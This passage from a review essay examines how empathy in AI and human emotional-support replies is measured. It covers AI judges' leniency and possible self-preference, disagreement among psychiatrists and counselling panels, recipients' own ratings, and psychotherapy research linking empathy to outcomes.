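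A constant bonus would do little harm, because researchers could subtract it and it wouldn't change which model ranked highest. Badawi and colleagues separate leniency from disagreement about ranking by calculating the intraclass correlation in two ways. One version measures absolute agreement, which falls when a judge is lenient, and on empathy it was between 0.29 and 0.50. The other ignores a constant difference and measures only whether the judge and the experts rank the models alike. It was between 0.84 and 0.91, which looks excellent.

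However, Badawi and colleagues calculated both versions from each model's average over all 1,000 conversations. The results therefore show how well a judge ranks nine models, but give little evidence of whether it can tell which of two replies is better. Even the ranking is uncertain with so few models, and GPT-4o's 0.84 has a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

The errors on single replies were large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy scores had a mean squared difference of 1.18 from the experts' scores. Its average leniency of 0.64 points accounts for 0.41 of that (0.64²). The remaining 0.77 corresponds to a typical error of almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The other three judges were about the same. Some of this error comes from noise in the experts' own scores, but a judge this imprecise is still much better suited to comparing systems over many conversations than to checking individual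 replies.

Badawi and colleagues also warn that AI judges are unreliable on safety, where the ordering version of the correlation was only 0.26 to 0.69. They suggest that the judges may lack the necessary expertise, but a ceiling effect could explain the low correlations just as well. The experts gave all nine models high marks for safety, with averages from 4.46 to 4.96, which left little difference for a judge to detect. The judges' scores were also closer in points to the experts' on safety than on any other quality. Because the test included few dangerous replies, neither the correlations nor the point differences show whether the judges would catch one.

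AI judges are not always lenient. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) collected Japanese dialogues about living with chronic illness and had several models write new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 dialogues from each model, and three online workers also scored each one. The table shows their average scores for general empathy on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Online workers |
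|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 |
| DeepSeek (32 billion parameters) | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 |

The AI judge scored the strongest models higher than people did and the weakest models lower, so no single correction would make its scores match theirs. It also scored o3-pro well above DeepSeek, while people rated the two equally empathetic and thought DeepSeek gave patients a slightly greater sense of security. The weakest models' low scores may be partly due to formatting, because She and colleagues automatically gave the lowest score to dialogues that didn't follow the required format.

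The judge's scores for single dialogues correlated moderately or strongly with people's for three of the models, but not at all for o3-pro. She and colleagues infer that Gemini couldn't assess a model more capable than itself, but the scores are too uniform to show that. On "emotion-specific empathy", o3-pro averaged 4.99 over 100 dialogues, so the judge took off only one point in total, and the correlation of 0.16 with people's scores depends entirely on that point. The judge failed to separate o3-pro's better replies from its worse ones, but it might have done so on a scale with more room at the top.

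The dialogues on which they differed most suggest that the AI judge and the human raters also used different criteria. When asked to explain its scores, Gemini cited politeness, accuracy and suitable advice. The human raters seemed to care more about whether the supporter acknowledged the patient's distress. In one case, o3-pro pointed out a patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it, which is constructive but can add to the pressure on someone already struggling. These raters were online workers, so lay people can be stricter than an AI judge when a polished reply doesn't acknowledge how the patient feels.

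The wording of the scale also matters. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots in which one model plays a person in distress and another scores the conversation on 19 measures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 57 conversations twice, first on a scale from 1 to 10 with a description of each range, then on a checklist of five yes-or-no criteria for each measure, scored by the share of criteria met.

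The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14 with the checklist. Ten of the 19 measures dropped by at least a point, including clinical appropriateness (from 7.7 to 4.0) and whether the empathy was genuine or manipulative (from 6.3 to 3.3), while five rose. GPT-5.5 ranked first on the ordinary scale and Claude Opus 4.7 on the checklist. Chacón Sartori describes the higher scores as inflated, but a checklist that allows no benefit of the doubt will tend to produce lower scores. Nobody compared either set with clinicians' scores on the same measures, so the experiment shows that the scores depend on the instructions but not which instructions give accurate ones.

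### Whether AI judges favour text like their own

An AI judge that gives higher scores to its own style would distort any comparison that includes its own model. Badawi and colleagues left out the scores judges gave their own models, so their data can't be used to measure this effect.

As a check, Chi and colleagues had both GPT-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max score an earlier set of about 9,000 replies by GPT-5.3. The two largely agreed, though Qwen's scores were slightly higher, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. This is reassuring, but GPT-5.3 might give lower scores in general and still score its own replies more leniently than other models' replies. The scores also measured how much of each behaviour a reply contained, so a high score for endorsement doesn't mean the reply was good.

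Isolating self-preference requires both judges to score both models' replies. If one judge is stricter overall, it should score every model lower than the other judge does by about the same amount. A smaller gap for its own family would suggest self-preference. Chacón Sartori's benchmark has this design, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scoring the same conversations.

| Model that replied | Claude judge | GPT judge | GPT judge stricter by |
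|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 8.63 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 8.00 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.05 | 7.47 | 0.58 |

The GPT judge was about 0.6 points stricter than the Claude judge with Claude and DeepSeek, but only 0.16 points stricter with GPT-5.5. The GPT judge may have favoured its own family by roughly 0.4 points, or the Claude judge may have marked GPT-5.5 down. With 19 conversations per model, chance could also produce a gap of this size. Both judges put the three models in the same order, and the Claude judge ranked GPT-5.5 above a Claude model, so any favouritism wasn't strong enough to decide the ranking.

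Chacón Sartori emphasises that the two judges were within a point of each other on 93% of scores. Agreement that close is fairly easy to reach because most scores on the ordinary scale were between 8 and 10. The two judges may also share biases, as Chacón Sartori acknowledges.

A broader preference for the way AI systems write could be a bigger problem, because using a judge from another company wouldn't remove it. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most AI replies open by paraphrasing the message and validating the feeling. Under the guide in Kumar and colleagues' prompt, the judge looks for almost the same things: validating before solving problems, and repeating the person's key words. Groh told Northwestern University that models have become good at "identifying the grammar and idioms of empathic expression". A judge that rewards those idioms could therefore overrate AI replies in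 general.

Kumar and colleagues' results don't show whether AI judges overrate such replies, because people wrote all the replies they tested. The judge's scores for those replies typically fell between those of the experts and the lay raters. In Badawi and colleagues' test, where models wrote nine out of ten replies, the judges overrated empathy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. This difference suggests that AI judges may be more lenient toward AI replies, but the two studies also used different judges, prompts and scales. A direct test would have experts and AI judges score human and AI replies to the same messages, and check whether the judges overrate the AI replies more. MentalAlign-70k includes a human reply to every message, so it could be used for a first attempt.

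### Why matching experts can't show that a judge exceeds them

AI judges sometimes agree with experts more closely than the experts agree with one another. This doesn't show that the AI judges are better, because researchers usually compare two individual experts with each other but compare the AI judge with the experts' average or median. An average contains less random error than one person's scores, so any rater will agree with it more closely.

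The size of this advantage is easy to estimate. Suppose two experts agree with each other at a weighted kappa of r, and a third expert is just like them. If all three use the scale in the same way, the third will agree with the average of the first two at about:

expected kappa = 4r / (3 + r)

The table applies this to Chi and colleagues' results.

| | Two experts with each other | Third expert with their average (estimate) | Qwen3.8-Max with their average | Claude Sonnet 5 with their average |
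|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The AI judges agree with the experts less than a third expert would on soothing and reframing. They appear to do better on endorsement, but the experts' kappa could be as high as 0.64, and a third expert would then reach about 0.70. Chi and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a victory for the AI judges. The same correction applies to Kumar and colleagues' study. If three experts agree at 0.58, a fourth would agree with their average at about 0.67, so the AI judge's 0.60 is slightly below what another expert might reach.

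Even with better data, an AI judge that detected an endorsement both experts had missed would score lower for it, as it would under consensus scoring. If the two experts' errors on endorsement are independent, a judge that made no errors would correlate only about 0.76 with their average. A correlation of 0.65 could therefore come from a judge that is more accurate than either expert, or from a less accurate one that tends to make the same errors they do.

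When experts barely agree, beating them means even less. In a small part of the EMPATH study, two licensed psychologists and an AI judge chose the better of two chatbot conversations. The judge agreed with one psychologist on 76% of 21 comparisons and with the other on 60% of 15. The psychologists agreed with each other on 47% of 17, about what they would have managed by tossing coins. Chacón Sartori takes the experts' mutual agreement as the standard that an AI judge has to meet, and calls the result preliminary. By that standard the judge passed, but almost any consistent judge might have done so. (One of the two chatbots also came from MindSurf, the company that employs Chacón Sartori.)

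Agreement with experts is still useful to measure because it can show that an AI judge applies a professional standard about as well as another professional would. That is enough for many practical purposes, and most lay raters don't do as well. To show that a judge is better than the experts, researchers need correct answers from another source, such as the writers' own accounts of what they felt or misreadings planted in the replies.

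## Disagreement among experts

Using experts' scores as the standard for empathy ratings assumes that other experts would have given similar scores. Several recent studies have tested this assumption on AI replies to people with serious mental health problems. Some panels barely agreed and others agreed closely.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to all 90. Three psychiatrists scored the 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each reply. They had first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and comparing practice ratings.

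The table shows each psychiatrist's average score and the intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist. A 5 is the best score on every factor, so a 5 for severity of harm means no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | Single-rater ICC | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
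| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Only about a fifth of the variation in a single psychiatrist's empathy scores came from differences between the replies. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of 0.435.

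The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to people with hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or delusions. On replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, a psychiatrist's score was typically 0.60 points from the average of the three. On replies about ADHD, the distance was 0.46. For comparison, two 4s and a 3 give a distance of 0.44. The psychiatrists therefore disagreed by a fair amount about everything, and somewhat more where a mistake could be fatal. The difference between the two groups of replies has a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.26, so it may be quite small.

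The experts disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI's role and recommends professional help. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), including 163 of the 170 that A scored 4. In a later interview, C said that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

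Jafari and colleagues trace these scores to three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A put safety first and generally passed a reply if it couldn't hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so failed even a safe reply if it was cold enough to make them close the chat. Psychiatrist C stressed culture and context, and pointed out that a chatbot has no information about who the user is or what help they can get. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed about principles, and that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement.

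### How much of the disagreement is principled

Most of the disagreement over boundaries and empathy came from stable differences in how strictly the three psychiatrists scored. Across the four models, a psychiatrist's score for boundaries differed from the mean of the three by 0.77 points on average. If each psychiatrist had given every reply their own average score, the difference would still have been 0.69. For empathy, the figures are 0.60 and 0.44.

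Stable differences can come from different principles or from different readings of the scale. The rubric describes a 2 for boundaries as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans." Many replies presumably had no disclaimer but didn't overstep, so they fitted only half of that description. C may have applied the first half literally. A 4 requires a "clear role statement", but A seems to have been willing to give a 4 without one. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what the rubric meant. To help show how much, raters could be asked separately whether a reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it should. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first question. If they still disagreed on the second, they would be disagreeing about principle.

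Jafari and colleagues also misread some of their evidence. They note that C gave the highest scores for likelihood and severity of harm, take this to mean that C saw the most danger, and present it as part of a coherent, demanding outlook. But under their rubric, high scores mean little danger. C rated the replies as safer and less empathic than the other two psychiatrists did, which is a reasonable combination but not the outlook the paper describes. B saw the most danger, although a different psychiatrist put safety first.

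The paper's reading of Krippendorff's alpha is also doubtful. Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, and Jafari and colleagues say this means that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. But differences in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If A gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, their scores for the same reply would always be two points apart, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would match about half the time. Alpha would be about −1, although neither psychiatrist had ranked any reply above another. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, which suggests that the three psychiatrists tended weakly to rank the replies the same way. Jafari and colleagues have published the ratings, so anyone can remove the differences in strictness and check how well the rankings match.

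Missing information probably explains some of the remaining disagreement. The psychiatrists saw one message and one reply, with no history and no chance to ask questions. B said that rating a reply meant imagining the person receiving it, and that another rater might imagine someone different. Two psychiatrists with the same principles could disagree for that reason alone. Giving them a short description of the person would show how often this happens.

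Ordinary error is harder to rule out, because each psychiatrist scored each reply only once. If C would have scored a fifth of the replies differently a month later, nobody could expect A to agree with C on more than four-fifths of them. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so it can't separate the effect of an outlook from the habits of the person who held it. The interviews took place after the ratings, and people tend to give tidier reasons afterward than they had at the time.

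Jafari and colleagues worry that longer calibration would push experts towards conformity and hide real differences. That is a good reason not to make psychiatrists agree on what an AI ought to disclose, but a weaker reason to leave the meaning of a score of 2 unsettled. A longer session could have clarified the wording, and any remaining disagreement would then be much better evidence that the experts differ on principle.

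### Other panels

Agreement was similarly low in a larger panel that had no calibration. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts, most with at least ten years' experience, to score 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one model played the counsellor and another the client. Eight to ten experts scored each session. The single-rater ICC was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four scales, including empathy and overall quality. It was 0.03 on the fifth, which covers how well a counsellor responds when a client argues against change. The simulated clients rarely did this, so the experts had little evidence on which to base their scores.

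Yet the panel as a whole distinguished between the two systems. Both used GPT-4 Turbo, one with a minimal prompt and the other with a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question. The structured version averaged 3.12 out of 5 for empathy and the minimal version 2.19. When Kiuchi and colleagues compared scores given by the same expert, the difference had a confidence interval of 0.51 to 1.35.

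Even experts this inconsistent can produce a clear and useful ranking of systems if enough of their ratings are averaged. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if a single rater has a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26, the average of nine raters has a reliability of 0.69 to 0.76. The paper gives 0.79 to 0.84, which corresponds to all 15 experts scoring every session.

Replacing the panel with an AI judge would have made the ratings more consistent but less accurate by the panel's standard. The four AI judges in the study largely repeated their own empathy scores, with ICCs from 0.84 to 0.93, but all four rated overall quality higher than the experts did, by 1.17 to 1.93 points.

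Other panels have agreed much more closely, even about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians assess 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and people with varying degrees of suicide risk. Three of the clinicians read each conversation and filled in a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Fixed rules then turned the answers into one of four categories for each of five aspects of safety. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

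When these clinicians disagreed, the disagreement was often extreme. In 28% of the mismatched pairs, one clinician's answers led to "best practice" and the other's to "high potential for harm". This is partly because a single harmful item puts a reply in the worst category, so two clinicians who differed on only one item could end up at opposite ends of the scale.

Agreement was about as high in a study of psychosis, the condition on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed most. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions, including whether a reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two raters answered them for 64 replies with a kappa of 0.80. Because neither rater had clinical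 training, this shows that people can apply clinicians' criteria consistently but leaves open whether clinicians agree with each other.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a much larger group of psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about severe mental health symptoms, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability.

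That figure appears to be raw agreement, so its meaning depends on how often the clinicians disliked the replies. If each clinician called half of them undesirable, 71% to 77% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.42 to 0.54. If each called only a fifth undesirable, kappa would be 0.09 to 0.28. The higher range is more likely, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations in which models often fail. On a graded scale, the same raw agreement can also give a higher kappa if near misses count as partial agreement. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people scoring AI counselling gave identical scores 74% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.675.

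### Why some panels agree more than others

| Panel | Raters | What they answered | Preparation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | 3 psychiatrists | Eight five-point scales | 90-minute calibration | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Kiuchi and colleagues | 15 counselling experts | Five five-point scales | No calibration | ICC 0.03 to 0.26 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians from one company | 30 specific items | Training, calibration and feedback | Alpha 0.77 |
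| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions | Guidance and practice examples | Kappa 0.80 |

Narrow questions seem to do the most to help experts agree. A psychiatrist scoring empathy from 1 to 5 has to decide what matters, how much each part matters and what separates one score from the next, while a clinician who only has to say whether a reply gives a crisis line makes none of those decisions. Kumar and colleagues' communication experts likewise agreed more about practical support than about whether a reply showed understanding.

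But narrow questions can hide a disagreement instead of resolving it, because whoever writes them has already decided what good support is. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down if it challenges a delusion, gives any advice beyond a referral or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI, which also worked with clinicians, published a model reply to someone who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply says that no aircraft can do that, suggests grounding exercises such as naming five visible things, and invites the person to continue. It would fail all three of Reese and colleagues' criteria. Two raters using those criteria could agree on that result even if the clinicians behind the two sets of standards disagreed about whether it was fair.

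The psychiatrists and the counselling experts agreed far less than the two people without clinical training, so professional status doesn't explain the pattern in the table. The students who scored therapy transcripts in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* were trained in the coding scheme but were not clinicians. They also agreed fairly well, with ICCs of at least 0.60 on four narrow aspects of empathy. Clinicians' own views of good care are part of what makes them worth consulting, but those views may also lower their agreement by making it harder to follow someone else's rubric.

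Training probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. Bentley and colleagues checked their clinicians' agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them feedback, but they acknowledge that a shared culture may also have raised agreement, since the clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Formal training in the motivational interviewing scales that Kiuchi and colleagues adapted takes about 40 hours, and even trained coders agree only fairly well on some of them.

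The replies also differed. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study put 31% of their ratings in the best category and 24% in the worst, so they had large differences to agree on. The psychiatrists' harm scores clustered near the safe end of the scale, which lowers the ICC even when raters give similar scores.

Pooling several questions into one statistic can overstate how well raters agree. Suppose two raters each say yes to 90% of replies on one question and 10% on another, choosing those replies independently and at random. They agree on 82% of replies for each question (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which is what chance predicts, so kappa is 0 for both. When a researcher pools the questions, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64, even though the raters agree only on which question usually gets a yes. Bentley and colleagues and Reese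 and colleagues both report pooled figures, so their raters may agree less well on individual questions than those figures suggest.

Comparing studies can't separate these explanations, because the panels with narrow questions also had different raters, replies and statistics. A direct test would give two groups of psychiatrists the replies from Jafari and colleagues' study, with one group using the original scales and the other a list of specific items.

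### Averaging the scores

Averaging experts' scores works well for random error, and it can also correct for differences in strictness if every expert scores every system. It fails when different experts score different systems. If expert A had scored one model and expert C another, and the two models were equally good, A's model would have scored about 1.24 points higher on empathy.

Comparisons with human therapists can have this problem. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, 65 university students with mild or moderate distress each had a 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which supervisors use to rate human therapists. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the chatbot averaged 38.1 out of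 66 after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies. It scored at least 40, the usual standard for competence, in 30 of its 65 sessions.

The 2.2-point gap is about 3% of the scale. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the most lenient and strictest psychiatrists differed by 14% of the scale on average. Different people had scored the human therapists, so a small difference in strictness could have created the gap or concealed a larger one. The graduate students also knew they were rating an AI, and they had only text, while the scale was designed for recordings in which raters can hear a therapist's tone.

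The pattern within the chatbot's scores is more trustworthy, because a rater who is strict about everything would lower all of them. The chatbot scored higher than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy, but lower on specific techniques such as identifying a client's key beliefs and adapting the treatment to the person. A total score, or any average that combines warmth with skill, hides that difference.

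Averaging experts' ratings can also hide a warning from one of them. Ratings of 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as ratings of 5, 5 and 2, but if the person was suicidal, the 2 may have come from the only clinician who noticed the danger. Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice because it helps determine which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them.

### Reporting the spread or modelling each outlook

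Publishing every expert's score takes almost no effort and lets readers see where experts disagree, which is a warning sign. Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each factor and treating strong disagreement as a reason for a system to act more cautiously or pass a case to a human.

With only three experts, though, it is hard to tell a disputed reply from a careless rating. Suppose every expert would agree on the right yes-or-no answer after careful thought, but each makes a mistake on 20% of replies. The three would agree on only 52% of replies (0.8³ + 0.2³), so nearly half would look contested when none was. Asking the experts to re-rate the replies they disagreed on would remove most of these false disagreements, and any replies that still divided them would merit a human's attention.

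Another option is to keep scores from experts with different outlooks separate. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical approach before they start rating, so that each score can be labelled with it. Developers could then train a model to predict how clinicians with each approach would score a new reply. A crisis line might give more weight to clinicians who put safety first, while a service for people who distrust doctors might prefer those who care most about keeping the conversation going. Choosing whose scores to favour is harder for a general chatbot, whose users may range from people in immediate danger to people annoyed with a flatmate.

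Modelling each outlook needs far more data than averaging the scores does. With one psychiatrist per outlook, a model would learn that psychiatrist's quirks along with the principles. It might also learn very little, because it could predict C's boundary scores correctly 92% of the time by always answering 2. C explained in the interview that a reply should tell people they are talking to an AI, and that explanation would be more useful to a developer than all 360 scores.

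## Recipients' own ratings and their link to recovery

Experts often disagree about what good support looks like, and other people are poor at guessing how understood a recipient felt. Asking recipients themselves may therefore be better, but it is less clear whether feeling understood helps them recover.

### How well other raters match recipients

Kumar and colleagues compared experts, lay raters and AI judges on four collections of conversations, one of which includes ratings by the recipients. On six of the nine questions about the replies in that collection, lay raters' scores were closer to the recipients' scores than experts' were. The median weighted kappa with recipients was 0.33 for lay raters and 0.11 for experts. The experts had agreed fairly well with one another on the same questions, so they shared a standard that differed from the recipients'.

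Lay raters may have a better sense of what it is like to receive such a reply. Like the recipients, they were online workers, and probably few in either group had learned professional rules about advice or paraphrasing. Another explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that both groups may have inflated their scores to seem kind. A recipient may not want to criticise a stranger who tried to help, and weighted kappa rises when two groups are equally generous.

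Generosity alone could explain the difference in kappa only if the experts' average score were much lower, though. Suppose lay raters and experts ranked the replies equally well, with the same spread of scores as the recipients, and lay raters also matched the recipients' average. The experts' average would then have to be two standard deviations lower to reduce kappa from 0.33 to 0.11. On a seven-point scale, that could easily be two or three points. A gap that large is possible, but I don't expect it to be the whole explanation. Comparing how each group ranked the replies, regardless of average scores, would show how much of the difference remains.

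### Feeling heard by an AI

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) describes an experiment in which 501 people recorded themselves talking about a complicated situation in their lives. Another 233 online workers each replied to one of these people, and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time, replied to the rest. The recipients then rated how heard they felt. According to the University of Southern California, where the researchers worked, the AI replies made people feel more heard than replies from untrained humans. The AI was also better at detecting emotions.

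These results fit the idea that people feel heard because someone has read their emotions correctly. But the AI and human replies probably differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't show that more accurate reading made people feel heard.

Recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. The researchers varied the stated source separately from the real one, according to *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course on experiments and statistics. Kumar and colleagues used only human-written replies, but some recipients may have thought a machine had written to them. Anyone rating the text alone couldn't have predicted the effect of that belief, which may be one reason why even the lay raters' scores matched recipients' own ratings so loosely.

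Later experiments with recipients have mostly had similar results, including those by Rubin and colleagues on AI labels and by Wenger and colleagues on people's own situations. But Raveendhran and Foulk cite other studies in which people found social behaviour from AI unfulfilling or inappropriate. They argue that people's response to AI support depends partly on their low initial expectations of its ability to feel emotions. If so, some of the AI's lead may come from pleasant surprise and could fade as people get used to good replies.

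Feeling heard is also different from feeling better. Yin and colleagues suggest that practical advice may be less effective at making people feel heard, but in the Manchester and Durham studies, such advice improved how people felt. Both findings could be right, because someone may feel less heard by a reply that explains a breathing technique and still be calmer after trying it.

### Empathy ratings and recovery in psychotherapy

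Psychotherapy researchers have tested for decades whether empathy ratings predict how clients fare. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between therapists' empathy and clients' outcomes, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.33. Squaring the correlation shows that empathy ratings can account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

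An earlier edition of this meta-analysis, *Empathy* (2011), gives separate correlations for each way of judging the therapist's empathy.

| How researchers measured empathy | Correlation with outcome | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Clients rated the therapist | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observers rated the therapist | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapists rated themselves | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy | 0.08 | 5 |

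Clients' ratings predicted outcomes best, although not significantly better than observers' ratings. The 2018 edition again found that all three kinds of rating predicted outcomes better than empathic accuracy did. Mad in America, a mental health website, reports that clients' ratings were again the best predictor.

The low figure for empathic accuracy suggests that accurate therapists may get no better results than inaccurate ones, in which case a model that reads emotions better may not help people more either. But the figure rests on only five results, and the studies typically tested how well therapists could predict a client's answers to a personality questionnaire or a list of symptoms. A therapist could correctly predict that a client will report poor sleep and still miss that the client is ashamed.

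A better method is to play back a recording of a session and compare the therapist's guesses about particular moments with the client's own account. According to the 2011 edition, nobody had yet used this method to study outcomes. *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions* (2019) tested how well therapists judged emotions. When therapists misjudged clients' positive emotions, the clients reported more symptoms at the next session. Because the misjudgments came before the symptom reports, this is more persuasive than a correlation at a single point in time, though a client who is getting worse may also be harder to read.

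Experts' ratings of therapists' skill have predicted outcomes poorly. *Therapist Adherence/Competence and Treatment Outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) found an average correlation with outcome of 0.07 for competence (how skilfully a therapist delivers a treatment) and 0.02 for adherence (how closely the therapist follows the treatment's methods). Neither differed significantly from zero. Skill may still matter. Researchers running treatment trials usually select and train their therapists, so the therapists may all have been fairly competent, with differences too small to predict much.

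Counting empathic behaviours hasn't predicted recovery well either. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples of clients in which researchers had recorded whether, or how often, therapists reflected back what clients said or felt. They found virtually no relation between these reflections and how well therapy went, either within sessions or after treatment. Expert raters and AI judges tend to agree most about visible behaviour, but a behaviour they score reliably can have little to do with recovery.

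Counting reflections also gives good and bad ones equal weight. In one transcript from the 2023 review, a therapist guesses wrongly about a client's self-criticism and ignores signs that the client is about to disagree, which briefly damages their relationship. Therapists may also reflect more often when a client is stuck, which would hide any benefit. The review found no quantitative research on how skilfully therapists delivered their reflections, so the quality of reflections may matter even if the number doesn't.

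### Whether empathy or improvement comes first

Even the meta-analysis's correlation of 0.28 doesn't show that empathy helps people recover. Clients who are already improving may credit their therapist and rate them as more empathic (reverse causation). Suppose 50 of 100 clients improve because they found a job or made a friend, not because of therapy. If 32 of those 50 call their therapist highly empathic, and 18 of the other 50 do, the correlation between rated empathy and improvement is 0.28.

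Something else may also affect both the rating and the outcome. A trusting client, for instance, might warm to the therapist more quickly and also get help from friends more easily.

The choice of studies can also make the link look stronger. The 2011 edition counted satisfaction with therapy as an outcome, and satisfied clients are likely to call their therapist empathic whether or not their symptoms improved. It also included only published studies. In related research on how well therapists work with clients from different cultures, *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* found an average correlation of 0.67 in published studies and 0.28 in unpublished dissertations. If empathy research has a similar bias, the real correlation is lower than the published one.

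Differences between therapists probably can't explain all of the link between clients' empathy ratings and their outcomes. *Integration and Conclusions* (2021), a chapter on research into therapists, reports that these differences account for about 5% to 8% of the variation in outcomes. If the ratings measured only a fixed quality of the therapist, their correlation with outcomes could be at most about 0.28, the square root of 0.08. The correlation in the 2011 edition was higher, at 0.32. The estimates come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the ratings partly reflect something that varies between clients of the same therapist.

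*A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health* found that young people in treatment for mental health problems and addiction were more likely to do well if they rated the alliance more highly than their therapist's other clients did. Therapists whose clients generally rated the alliance highly did not have better outcomes. The alliance is the working relationship between client and therapist, so these ratings cover more than empathy.

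One explanation is that some pairs of people work well together, and another is that hopeful clients rate everything more favourably and also recover more often. The analysis couldn't separate the two. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a model's average rating may be a poor guide to how its users fare, but a low rating from one user could still be a useful warning that the user is doing badly.

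In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, higher empathy scores for helpline counsellors went with lower distress among callers at the end of the call. The correlation was about −0.4 on two of the three empathy scales, and weaker and not significant on the third. The scores had almost no correlation with callers' distress at the start, so the counsellors with high scores hadn't simply spoken to calmer people. Reverse causation is still possible, because a rater who hears a caller calm down may give the counsellor a higher empathy score.

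### Supporters' ratings of themselves

People who offer support seem to be poor judges of how well they did. In Kumar and colleagues' role-play experiment, 87% of supporters believed they had shown understanding, compared with 9% according to an AI judge. Similarly, 74% believed they had encouraged the other person to say more, but the AI judge agreed in only 18% of cases.

The supporters rated themselves too generously, and their ratings were also almost unrelated to the AI judge's scores. Their ratings accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in the judge's scores for showing understanding, and 2.7% for encouraging the other person to talk.

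The supporters could still have been right in some cases. Their partner was a model playing a role, so no real recipient could say whether the words had helped. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients tend to be generous and may feel heard as soon as they notice that someone means to comfort them, so some of the people the AI judge marked down might have satisfied a real person in distress.

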